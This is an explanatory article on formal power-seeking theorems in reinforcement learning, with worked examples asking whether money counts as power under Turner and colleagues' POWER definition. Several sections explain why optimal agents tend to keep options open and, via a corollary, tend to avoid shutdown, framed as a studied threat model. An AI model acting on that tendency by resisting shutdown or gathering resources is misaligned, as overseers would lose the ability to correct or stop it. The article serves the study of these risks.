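# Formal power-seeking results and whether money fits them

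## The question and the concepts it needs

Formal power-seeking results are theorems about what an ideally competent agent would do across a wide range of possible goals. They belong to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn how to act. They formalise the older suspicion that agents with very different goals may still have reason to secure the same means, such as their own survival or control over resources. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves that most goals favour actions that keep more options open in environments with certain symmetries. The paper defines "most" exactly.

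The theorems of Turner and colleagues contributed to a dispute over whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued that they would, while sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the worry came from projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They illustrate this with the proverb "money is power", since money helps with many goals. A person under physical restraint has little power in this sense because they can pursue few goals.

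The theorems that follow concern states of an environment and the transitions between them, and money appears nowhere in the mathematics. The illustrations include a graph of a handful of states, Pac-Man and a robot that moves through rooms, and none of them involves buying or selling. The closing discussion is the only part that returns to resources. There, Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents would usually gather resources as a way of gaining power, and that this would leave other agents around them worse off. They present this as an extrapolation and caution that in most real tasks the agent cannot see the whole situation, that trained systems rarely act optimally, and that no formal account yet exists of when power-seeking disempowers others. Money may well fit their definition of power, but that depends on balances, prices and sellers, which the theorems do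 not cover.

### States, goals and attainable utility

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models choice using a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. Turner and colleagues assume both sets are finite. Since these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, a state has to contain everything about the past that still matters.

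In a simple example, an agent stands at a shop counter with one coin. Water is free, bread costs one coin and cake costs two, and the agent picks one good and keeps it for ever. The model needs one state for standing at the counter with a coin and one for each good. From the counter, one action leads with certainty to the water and another to the bread, but no action leads to the cake because the agent cannot afford it. The model treats the shopkeeper's willingness to exchange bread for a coin as a fixed feature of the transition function, not as the choice of a second agent.

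So far the agent has no goal. A reward function supplies one by assigning a number to every state. Turner and colleagues define the environment without rewards, so that they can hold it still and vary the goal. Let the agent receive 0.8 for each step with bread, 0.3 for each step with water and nothing at the counter. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, and in the shop the only real choice is between taking the bread and taking the water. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a factor between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies reward for every step of delay. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is then the expected sum

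R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R is the reward function and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow under the policy. With γ at 0.9, taking the bread is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + …, which comes to 7.2. Taking the water is worth 2.7.

Attainable utility, which textbooks call optimal value, is the highest value that any policy achieves from a given state under a given reward function. An optimal policy is one that achieves it. At the counter, attainable utility is 7.2. If the rewards of bread and water are swapped, so that the agent prefers water, it stays at 7.2 because the agent takes the other good. But for an agent that already holds the bread, the swap lowers attainable utility from 8 to 3, because that agent can no longer choose. Turner and colleagues build their measure of power, which they write as POWER, from an average of attainable utility over many reward functions.

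The discount rate determines how long the agent will wait for a reward. Suppose the bread must bake first, so the agent spends one step by the oven without reward. Under the original goal, bread is still the better choice if γ is above 0.375. Below that, the agent takes the water. Earning money involves a similar wait, because an agent usually gives something up now for a coin and benefits only later.

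"Attainable" here means that some policy would attain the value, even if the agent could not find that policy. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win. Achieving optimal value requires an agent that knows how its environment works and finds the best policy in it. For agents that fall short of this, Turner and colleagues also define a version of the measure that counts only the policies an agent would actually come up with.

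Turner's interest in power began with an earlier design, which he described on AXRP, a podcast about AI research. The design penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals, so the agent walks around a box instead of pushing it irreversibly into a corner. Turner could not explain formally why protecting random goals should also protect the goals that people have, and he wrote the paper on power to find out. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that maximising power in the real world would amount to accruing a lot of generally useful resources. Turner agreed with this version of the conjecture but did not give a proof.

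### Instrumental convergence

The standard formulation of the older suspicion is the instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. The thesis holds that there are several instrumental goals that would, if attained, raise the chances of an agent's final goal being realised, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

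The clause about situations matters a good deal for money. Bostrom notes that filing a tax return may be a fairly convergent goal for people in contemporary societies, because it prevents trouble that would interfere with many other goals. Filing a return is useless where there is no tax office. So a means can serve nearly every goal and still be useful only because of the surrounding institutions.

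Bostrom discusses five categories of convergent value: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. The resources in his argument are time, space, matter and energy, which an agent with mature technology could use for almost any purpose. He mentions wealth when discussing human beings, who often accumulate it for status, friends and influence. His central case is a superintelligent agent without significant rivals, which would presumably have little use for a currency. He expects such an agent to gather resources without limit under an extremely wide range of final goals.

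Bostrom is more cautious about agents that compete with others of similar power. Latecomers may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach, and he admits that strategic considerations complicate the reasons for acquiring resources in ways nobody fully understands. Money is useful only when there are others to deal with, so he leaves unsettled the case in which money matters. His argument for acquiring matter and energy does not extend to that case without further work.

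### What money is

Economists commonly define money by what it does. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), lists three functions. Money is a store of value, which people expect to keep its worth reasonably predictably. It is a unit of account, in which sellers state their prices. It is also a medium of exchange, which people accept so that they can later exchange it for the goods they want. In some prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, even non-smokers traded goods for cigarettes because other prisoners would accept cigarettes as payment.

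These functions usually go together, though not always. A house may hold its value for decades, but it can't be used for everyday purchases. After the First World War, the German mark lost value so fast that goods priced at one mark in 1918 cost over 300 billion marks in 1923, and some Germans began to trade in other currencies.

Storing value and serving as a medium of exchange are the functions of money that matter most for questions about power. An agent that stores value can put off deciding what it wants. An agent that holds a medium of exchange can trade it for any of many different goods. Money is also fungible, which means that any unit buys what any other unit of the same denomination buys. A single number, the balance, therefore describes the whole holding, which is not true of a collection of houses or paintings. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) apply a similar test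 to digital assets in the *Crypto Assets Compilation Guide* (2026), a draft manual for statisticians. They describe fungible assets as divisible and not unique, and non-fungible tokens as unique and indivisible.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, call a related property singleness. It requires a dollar in one form of money to be worth the same as a dollar in any other when people settle a debt, even in a crisis (BIS, *Anchoring trust in money*, 2026). Without singleness, one number would no longer describe a balance, because it would matter which bank or issuer stood behind each part of it.

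### Who owes what to whom

A modeller can represent a balance as a number, but most real money is a debt that somebody owes to the holder. McLeay and colleagues explain that a banknote is an IOU from the central bank to whoever holds it. For most of the period before 1931, the holder could demand gold for it at the Bank of England. Since then, the Bank has repaid notes only with other money that it issues.

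A bank deposit is an IOU from a commercial bank to its customer. When the customer pays a shop by card, the banking sector owes the customer less and the shop more, and no object changes hands. Deposits are the usual form of money. According to the Bank of England's *What is money?*, 96% of money in the United Kingdom is electronic and 4% is cash.

Digital tokens differ on this point. A private company issues a stablecoin such as Tether or USDC, backs it with assets and has a liability to the holder, according to the trade journal IFC Review's *IMF now officially tracks Bitcoin in cross border finance*. Nobody owes anything to the holder of a bitcoin. *The recording of crypto assets in macroeconomic statistics*, by IMF staff, therefore classifies fungible tokens with a corresponding liability as financial assets and those without one, such as bitcoin, as non-financial assets. In 2014, McLeay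 and colleagues compared digital currencies to gold because people held them as an asset and seldom paid with them.

A depositor relies on the bank to carry out a payment, whereas control of bitcoin requires only a private key, a secret string of characters that authorises transfers. Anyone who learns the key can move the coins, and a holder who loses it permanently loses access to them, according to the IMF manual. Two agents with equal balances may therefore depend on different people to spend them.

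### Three claims inside the proverb

"Money is power" combines claims that can be true or false separately. One claim, about value, is that a larger balance raises an agent's formal power, so that it can attain more on average over many goals. In the shop, a second coin would let the agent buy the cake. This would help an agent that ranks cake highest but not one that wants only water. The average gain depends on how many goals are of each kind and on what the goods cost.

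Whether most goals favour acquiring money is a separate question. An agent has to spend time or give something up to earn a coin, and under many goals the coin may not be worth the effort or sacrifice. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for fewer goals than its alternative, so greater power alone does not show that most goals favour an action. Bostrom's thesis as a whole is also disputed. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine it, supposing that an agent's desires are drawn at random. The paper finds, among other things, biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's desires as they are, neither of which is by itself a reason to earn money.

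Both of these claims depend on what other agents do, which is hidden in the shop model's transition function. A coin always buys bread in the model because the modeler specified that it does. In an actual shop, a seller with their own goals has to accept the coin, set the price, and leave the customer with the rest of their money. McLeay and colleagues observe that Robinson Crusoe has no need of money while he is alone on his island, where he eats the berries he gathers and the animals he hunts. A chest of coins would leave his attainable utility unchanged for almost any goal other than having the coins themselves.

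## Power as average attainable value: the definition and the theorems

To turn average attainable utility into a measure of power, Turner and colleagues make some adjustments. For a state s, a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 and a probability distribution of reward functions, they define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function from the distribution, V(s, γ) is the attainable utility of s under R, and E denotes the average over the distribution.

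The formula subtracts R(s) because POWER should measure control over the future, and the agent receives R(s) whatever it does next. The remaining rewards begin one step later, so each carries a factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. Multiplying by 1 − γ corrects for the length of the sum. A reward of r at every step forever adds up to r/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the factor 1 − γ brings it back to r. POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards.

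In the shop example, the agent values either bread at 0.8 and water at 0.3 or the reverse, and each goal has probability one half. With γ at 0.9, attainable utility at the counter is 7.2 under both goals. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9, gives the counter a POWER of 0.8. Once the agent holds the bread, attainable utility without the present state's reward is 7.2 under one goal and 2.7 under the other, so POWER is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.55. The counter's POWER is 0.25 higher because the agent can still choose there.

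### POWER in a small map

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small map, described here as a set of rooms. From a junction, the agent can enter a dead end that it can never leave, a corridor to the left or a corridor to the right. The left corridor leads to rooms 1 and 2. The agent can stay in room 1 indefinitely, but from room 2 it must return to room 1 on the next step. The right corridor leads to rooms 3 and 4, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. Each place on the map has a reward drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

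At the dead end, the agent receives the same reward at every later step. That reward is a uniform random number, which averages 1/2, so the dead end has POWER 1/2. In room 3, the agent can stay or move to room 4 and remain there, so it receives the larger of two random numbers at every later step. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so room 3 has POWER 2/3. With n places to settle in, all reachable within one step, POWER would be n/(n + 1), so each additional place adds less than the one before.

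Room 1 falls between the dead end and room 3. If room 1 has the higher reward, the agent stays there. If room 2 has the higher reward, the agent alternates between the two rooms, since it cannot stay in room 2. On the next step, and on every second step after that, it receives the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the steps in between it receives the reward of room 1, which averages 1/2. Discounting and rescaling these rewards gives

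POWER(room 1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

When γ is 0.9, this is about 0.588. It approaches 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step and 7/12 (about 0.583) for a perfectly farsighted one. So a state's POWER depends on the agent's patience as well as the map.

Turner and colleagues also prove some general bounds. POWER never exceeds the expected reward of the best state in the environment, and it equals that reward if the agent can get to every state in one step and stay there. If an agent can move between two states with certainty, in one step and in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the difference is at most 0.1. A farsighted agent therefore loses little POWER through a move it can quickly undo, and large losses come from moves that are irreversible or slow to reverse.

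An older measure, empowerment, is defined in a deterministic world as the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about within a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and give an example in which the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. Empowerment also does not depend on the discount rate. In another of their examples, two states have the same empowerment, although only one lets the agent choose its early and late rewards independently.

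### Positions and choices

POWER is defined for states, but it can also be used to compare actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. Power-seeking in this sense is relative, so a policy can seek POWER at one step and give it up at the next.

POWER measures how good a position is on average over many goals, but it doesn't predict what an agent will do. To predict that, Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action, which is the probability that a reward function drawn from the distribution has an optimal policy that takes the action.

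Both quantities also depend on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER on the map, and entering it is optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that hold for any starting distribution. They compare what an agent can do from different states, without reference to goals, and then examine what happens when they swap the rewards those states have under each goal.

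### Visit distributions and copies

A visit distribution records how much time an agent spends in each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. An agent that takes the bread at the shop counter spends one step at the counter and every later step in the bread state. With γ at 0.9, the visit distribution is 1 for the counter, 9 for the bread (the sum of 0.9, 0.81 and so on) and 0 for everything else. Multiplying each entry by the reward of that state and adding the results gives the value of the policy, here 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. F(s) is the set of visit distributions for all the policies the agent could follow from state s. Attainable utility is the highest value that any distribution in F(s) gives for a given reward function.

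An agent could alternate between rooms 3 and 4, but no reward function makes this strictly better than settling in one of them. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated, and their proofs can leave it off the list. Alternating between rooms 1 and 2 is not dominated, because an agent that wants to be in room 2 has no better way to spend time there.

F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if some relabelling of the states turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s). The relabelling φ may only swap pairs of states or leave states unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original labels. Suppose φ swaps room 1 with room 3 and room 2 with room 4. Staying in room 1 becomes staying in room 3, and alternating between rooms 1 and 2 becomes alternating between rooms 3 and 4. Both are possible from room 3, so F(room 3) contains a copy of F(room 1). F(room 1) does not contain a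 copy of F(room 3), because settling in room 4 has no counterpart on the left.

### A vote among relabelled goals

The same relabelling can act on a goal by exchanging the rewards of the states it swaps. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues say that one state has at least as much POWER as another for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions give the first state more POWER as give it less. They compare this to a vote in which ties count for neither side, and write the relation as ≥ₘₒₛₜ. The definition also covers distributions of reward functions, since reassigning rewards turns one distribution into another.

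Suppose an environment has three states. State A is a dead end. From B, the agent can stay or move permanently to C. The rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and there are six ways to assign them to the states. In two of the six, A has the highest reward and therefore more POWER than B. In the other four, the highest reward is at B or C, and B has more POWER because the agent can reach either from there. The split is the same for any three different rewards.

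"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, because an even split satisfies the definition, and so does a tie in every case. Turner and colleagues therefore add conditions under which the converse fails, which guarantees a strict majority for at least some starting distributions. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, with larger majorities where more power is at stake. The definition also gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, which is open to dispute.

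### More options, more POWER

Proposition 6.6 compares two states, s and s′. Its condition is that F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′). Rewards must also be bounded, so that the averages exist. Then for every discount rate from 0 to 1,

POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ)

If s also has a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copied set, the converse fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Room 3 meets both conditions relative to room 1, because the agent can settle in room 4.

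The proof uses the swap. Suppose that some distribution D gives s′ more POWER than s, against the proposition. Exchange the rewards according to φ and call the new distribution φD. Whatever the agent could do from s′ under the old rewards now has a counterpart from s that pays the same. So s has at least as much POWER under φD as s′ had under D. Because φ undoes itself, the argument also works in the other direction, and s′ has no more POWER under φD than s had under D. With the distribution written after a bar, the steps form a chain:

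POWER(s′ | φD) ≤ POWER(s | D) < POWER(s′ | D) ≤ POWER(s | φD)

The two ends of the chain show that s has more POWER than s′ under φD. Every distribution that favors s′ is therefore paired with one that favors s. Because φ sends different distributions to different distributions, no two of those favoring s′ share a partner, so they cannot outnumber those favoring s. In the three-state example, assigning 0.9 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.2 to C favors A. Swapping the values of A and B gives 0.5 to A and 0.9 to B, which favors B.

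The proposition compares only two states at a time. For most goals the dead end has no more POWER than room 1, and for most goals room 1 has no more than room 3. But the two majorities may not contain exactly the same goals, so the full order of all three states need not hold for most goals.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state s. Its basic condition, which resembles that of Proposition 6.6, is that the visit distributions of policies that take a at s contain a copy of the visit distributions of policies that take a′. The proposition has one part about POWER and one about choice, and each needs a further condition.

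For the part about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to s after taking a′. The expected POWER of the state that follows a is then at least as high, for most goals, as the expected POWER of the state that follows a′. For the part about choice, no third action at s may give access to any state that the agent can reach through a or a′, unless it has exactly the same effects as one of them. If P(s, a, γ) is the optimality probability of a, then

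P(s, a, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(s, a′, γ)

Both parts hold for every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If taking a also allows a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, the converse statements fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The POWER part follows from the argument already given for states. For the choice part, suppose that a′ is optimal under some reward function and a is not. After the swap, the best plan that began with a′ has a counterpart that begins with a and has the same value. Plans that begin with a′ are now worth at most what the best plan beginning with a was worth before, which is less than the optimal value. Plans that begin with any other action never visit a state whose reward has changed, so their value stays the same. So a is now optimal and a′ is not. Without the condition on third actions, a plan that begins with one of them might gain value from the swap and be worth more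 than any plan that begins with a or a′.

At the junction on the map, going right meets all these conditions relative to going left, so most goals favour going right. This is only because the agent can settle in room 4 but not in room 2. The strength of the tendency depends on γ. If the rewards of all places are drawn from the same distribution and the agent cares only about the next step, the left and right corridors are equally likely to be the better choice.

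An agent at the shop counter with one coin can take either the water or the bread, and it keeps that good for ever. The options that follow each action contain a copy of those that follow the other, so the proposition gives neither action an advantage. By contrast, Turner and colleagues suggest that when a robot crosses a room with a vase in it, optimal policies tend not to break the vase at once, because doing so would strictly reduce what the robot can do later.

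Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the copy condition is hard to satisfy. It has to hold step by step, so a three-step path on one side must match a three-step path on the other. Many environments have more options on one side but no such match.

### Where farsighted agents end up

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by considering only the long run. It applies to agents with γ equal to 1, which maximise their average reward over an endless future and disregard any reward they collect before settling into their long-run behaviour. Turner and colleagues call the policies of such agents average-optimal. An agent's average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, which they call a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. If an agent settles in room 3, its RSD assigns 1 to that room, however long it took to get there, and if it alternates between rooms 1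 and 2, its RSD assigns one half to each.

Let L and M be two sets of RSDs that the agent can bring about from s. The theorem requires that L contains a copy of M. It also requires that the RSDs in L and M have no states in common with any other non-dominated RSD available from s. Write P(L) for the probability that some average-optimal policy leads to an RSD in L. Then

P(L) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(M)

The converse fails if L has a non-dominated RSD beyond the copy. Informally, farsighted agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes.

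The proof again pairs each goal that counts against the claim with one that supports it, by swapping rewards only among states that appear in L or M. All other relevant outcomes involve different states, so the swap does not change their average reward and cannot make any of them overtake L.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x. Suppose that the agent can settle for ever in x and could also settle for ever in at least one other state, y. Take M to be the outcome of settling in x and L to be every other outcome. Swapping x with y turns M into part of L, and nothing remains outside the two sets, so the theorem's second condition is satisfied automatically. For most goals,

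P(all outcomes except x) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(x)

The converse fails if the agent could also settle in a third state, and it can fail by a large margin. For example, if an agent can settle in any of ten states and has no other long-run outcome worth choosing, x is the best of them in only one in ten of the ways to assign them ten different rewards.

The corollary is the basis for the claim that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. An agent that ends up elsewhere must have avoided shutdown, so avoiding it is average-optimal for most goals. Similarly, Pac-Man enters a terminal "game over" state when a ghost catches him, but can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes while he is alive. Avoiding immediate death is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the score.

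The corollary implies much less about states that the agent can leave. It implies only that, for most goals, a robot will not stay forever on a given spot in the middle of a room. The robot might still stop there for a while or pass through it often.

These results cover only γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding extension for optimality probability to future work.

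### When seeking POWER is a detour

Proposition 6.12 is the POWER counterpart of Theorem 6.13. When γ = 1, if the RSDs available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER for most goals. The two results agree at forks where each action leads to a separate set of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action leading to the larger set then seeks more POWER and is average-optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

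When the paths rejoin, the action that leads to the state with higher POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which, for a farsighted agent with uniform random rewards, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3. But going north has an optimality probability of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for going north-east.

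The following layout produces these figures. North leads to a camp, where the agent can stay forever or walk on to a crossroads. North-east leads straight to the crossroads, and from there the agent can settle in either of two towns. From the camp, the agent can end up in any of three places (the camp or either town), and the best of three uniform random numbers averages 3/4. From the crossroads, it can end up only in one of the two towns, which gives 2/3. Going north is optimal only if the camp is the best of the three places, which is the case for one goal in three. For the other goals, going through the camp delays the agent's arrival in the town it prefers.

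A mean and a majority can disagree in this way because a mean depends on the size of each gain. The third of goals that rank the camp highest gain 1/4 per step on average from access to it, which raises the mean over all goals by 1/12. The other two thirds gain nothing from access and would arrive slightly later. POWER includes the gain because it is an average, and the delay does not affect it when γ is 1. Optimality probability depends only on how many goals each route serves better. A similar question arises for an agent that could earn a coin if most of its possible goals do not require the coin.

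This case is consistent with Theorem 6.13, which concerns where the agent ends up, not which action it takes first. The agent does tend to end up in one of three places rather than in one of any two. Proposition 6.9 does not apply, because the route through the camp is one step longer and the visit distributions through north contain no copy of those through north-east.

### The limits of the theorems

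Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, but they do not prove this. Their example of an agent with limited knowledge shows how much optimality can matter. The agent starts in a state with an enormous number of actions, half leading left and half leading right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third.

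An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three final states, than on the left, where it can choose between two. But an agent that explores by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so in practice it has more choice on the left. With uniform random rewards and γ equal to 1, the version of POWER for suboptimal agents gives the starting state a value of 1/2 if the agent acts at random. The value rises to 3/4 once the agent can reach the three easily found final states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. The agent gains this power by learning, without any change in the environment. Turner later extended the results on power-seeking to a wide range of suboptimal decision procedures.

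If nothing is known about the goal, Turner and colleagues would expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. But designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the actual goal is not an arbitrary member of its orbit. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not favour harmful power-seeking.

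The symmetry conditions require a swap of states that turns one set of long-run outcomes exactly into part of another. Irregular randomness in an environment can make the two sets differ slightly in their probabilities, so that no such swap exists and the theorems do not apply.

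## What a balance of money adds to attainable value

The theorems compare sets of options, so to include money a modeller has to specify which options each coin makes available. Adding more goods to the shop is enough to do this. Good i costs i coins, so good 0 (the water) is free, good 1 (the bread) costs one coin, and good 2 (the cake) costs two. An agent at the counter with b coins must immediately pick one good it can afford, and it keeps that good for ever. Each good's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The shop model is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Turner and colleagues.

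### POWER as a function of the balance

With b coins, the agent can afford b + 1 goods, numbered 0 to b. Whatever its goal, it takes the affordable good with the highest reward, M, and receives M at every later step. POWER rescales that stream of rewards to M, so it does not depend on the discount rate. It equals the average value of the largest of b + 1 uniform random numbers.

The chance that all b + 1 numbers lie below some level x is x to the power b + 1. The best of them therefore exceeds x with probability 1 − x^(b+1), and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the average, 1 − 1/(b + 2). This is the earlier figure of n/(n + 1) for n places to settle in, with n equal to b + 1:

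POWER(b coins) = (b + 1)/(b + 2)

This comes to 1/2 with no coins, 2/3 with one, 3/4 with two and 9/10 with eight. The next coin adds

(b + 2)/(b + 3) − (b + 1)/(b + 2) = 1/((b + 2)(b + 3))

so the first coin is worth 1/6, the second 1/12 and the ninth only 1/110.

The two factors in the denominator reflect how often another coin helps and how much it adds when it does. The next coin gives access to one more good, which has a 1/(b + 2) chance of being the best of the b + 2 goods now within reach. When it is the best, it beats the runner-up by 1/(b + 3) on average. For an agent with eight coins, a ninth adds nothing under nine goals in ten and an average of 1/11 per step under the rest. As the balance grows, another coin helps under fewer goals and adds less under each of them.

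Returns diminish in this way for any distribution of rewards, as long as the goods' rewards are independent draws from it and each extra coin makes exactly one more good affordable. With other prices, returns may not diminish. If a shop offers only free water and a bicycle for five coins, the first four coins add nothing and the fifth adds 1/6. Returns also may not diminish if more expensive goods are better. If good i were worth i/10 under every goal, each of the first ten coins would add 1/10.

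### Why more coins never hurt

An agent with two coins can buy anything that an agent with one coin can buy. It may have a coin left over, but so far the end state includes only which good the agent holds, so the spare coin doesn't affect any goal. Economists call this assumption free disposal. Under it, the budget set (everything the agent can afford) with two coins contains the budget set with one.

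An agent with two coins can choose anything it could choose with one, so its best option is at least as good. Leaving aside any reward for standing at the counter, which POWER subtracts, attainable value is therefore at least as high with two coins as with one for every reward function. Proposition 6.6 would establish this only for most reward functions. The shop argument requires no relabelling or probability distribution because it holds for each reward function separately. For example, an agent that wants only water is no better or worse off with the second coin.

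Decision theorists study the same comparison as a choice between menus. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) describes it as natural for anyone who values flexibility to rank a menu at least as high as any menu it contains. This condition doesn't rank two menus when neither contains the other. For example, a voucher for either bread or a bun offers more options than a voucher for a cake, but a customer who most wants cake would prefer the cake voucher.

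One way to settle such cases is to count the options. Here the count agrees with the definition of "most goals", since swapping cake with bread turns the smaller menu into part of the larger one. But counting is a further assumption, and *Best Complete Approximations* finds that ranking by count is not the complete ranking closest to containment, by its measure of distance between rankings. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves the more general result that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might face.

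Balances in a single currency avoid this difficulty. At the same prices, the budget set of a larger balance contains that of a smaller one. This is because money is fungible and can be exchanged for any good for sale, whereas a voucher covers only the goods named on it. Balances therefore rank agents more completely than most other assets do, but only among agents who hold the same currency and face the same prices.

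### When leftover coins matter

Now suppose the end state also records the coins that the agent keeps. An agent with one coin can end up with water and one coin, or with bread and no coins. An agent with two coins can end up with water and two coins, bread and one coin, or cake and no coins. The two agents have no end states in common, because the price of the good plus the leftover coins always equals the starting balance. An agent with two coins therefore can't achieve a goal that rewards only ending with bread and no coins, although an agent with one coin can.

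The copy condition still holds, as shown by swapping "water and one coin" with "water and two coins", "bread and no coins" with "bread and one coin", and the two starting positions with each other. This turns each of the poorer agent's options into one of the richer agent's, and the richer agent can also get the cake. Proposition 6.6 then implies that two coins give at least as much POWER as one for most goals, but no longer for every goal, because holding coins now lowers the value of an outcome under some goals.

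Three of the five possible outcomes are open to the richer agent and two to the poorer one. If the five rewards are all different, the richer agent therefore does better in three fifths of the ways to assign them. For agents with b + 1 and b coins, this majority is (b + 2)/(2b + 3), which falls towards one half as b grows. If each outcome has its own independent uniform reward, the POWER formula stays the same, because an agent with b coins still has b + 1 outcomes to choose from.

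| Coins held | POWER | Added by the next coin | Goals the next coin helps if leftovers are irrelevant (it harms none) | Goals the next coin helps if leftovers matter (it harms the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/20 | 1/4 | 4/7 |
| 8 | 9/10 | 1/110 | 1/10 | 10/19 |

The same gain in POWER can therefore arise in different ways. With eight coins, a ninth adds 1/110 to POWER whether it helps a tenth of goals and does not affect the rest, or helps slightly more than half and harms the rest almost as much.

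The stronger result holds again if the agent can abandon coins as it buys. The richer agent can then abandon a coin and reach any outcome the poorer one can, so it does at least as well for every goal, including goals that penalise coins. An agent with one coin has three possible outcomes (water with or without the coin, and bread), which gives POWER 3/4. An agent with two coins has six, which gives 6/7. These figures exceed the earlier 2/3 and 3/4 only because the model now counts different amounts of leftover money as different outcomes.

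The modeller decides what a state records, and that choice can matter a great deal. On AXRP, Filan used Pac-Man as an example. If every game ends on the same "game over" screen that doesn't show the score, perfectly farsighted agents have no general tendency to stay alive. Turner agreed and described a more extreme case, in which goals can depend on the full record of an agent's actions and observations. In a deterministic environment, just as many of those goals favour one action as another.

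Money can lose its advantage in the shop for the same reason. Suppose an agent may ask for a good that it can't afford, but must leave permanently if refused. Suppose the end state also records the starting balance and which good the shopkeeper refused, and goals may reward refusals like any other outcome. The agent then has the same number of possible outcomes at every balance, and POWER no longer depends on money. Hardly anyone wants to be refused, but the claim that money brings power depends on excluding goals that reward refusals, or at least on giving them little weight.

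### Indirect utility and what averaging adds

Economists already have a function for the best that money can buy. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, define the indirect utility function as

v(p, w) = max u(x) subject to p · x ≤ w

where x lists the quantity of each good, p lists the prices, w is the consumer's wealth and u is the consumer's utility. So v(p, w) is attainable utility for one goal, with prices and wealth in place of a state. Multiplying all prices and wealth by the same number leaves the budget set unchanged, and v with it, so a count of coins means nothing without a price list.

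More wealth never lowers v because, as already explained, the budget sets are nested. To show that more wealth strictly raises v, Levin and Milgrom assume local non-satiation, which means that close to any bundle of goods there is another that the consumer likes better. Such a consumer always spends everything. If wealth then rises, the old bundle leaves some money unspent, and the consumer can afford a slightly different bundle that is better.

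Shop customers do not satisfy this assumption, because each wants only one good. For one goal, attainable value therefore rises in steps. If water is worth 0.4, bread 0.7, cake 0.5 and a pie 0.9, the best reward per step is 0.4 with no coins, 0.7 with one or two, and 0.9 with three. In the textbook model, wealth also buys larger quantities. Wolitzky explains in *Consumer Theory*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that the consumer should spend an extra dollar on whichever good gives the most additional utility per dollar.

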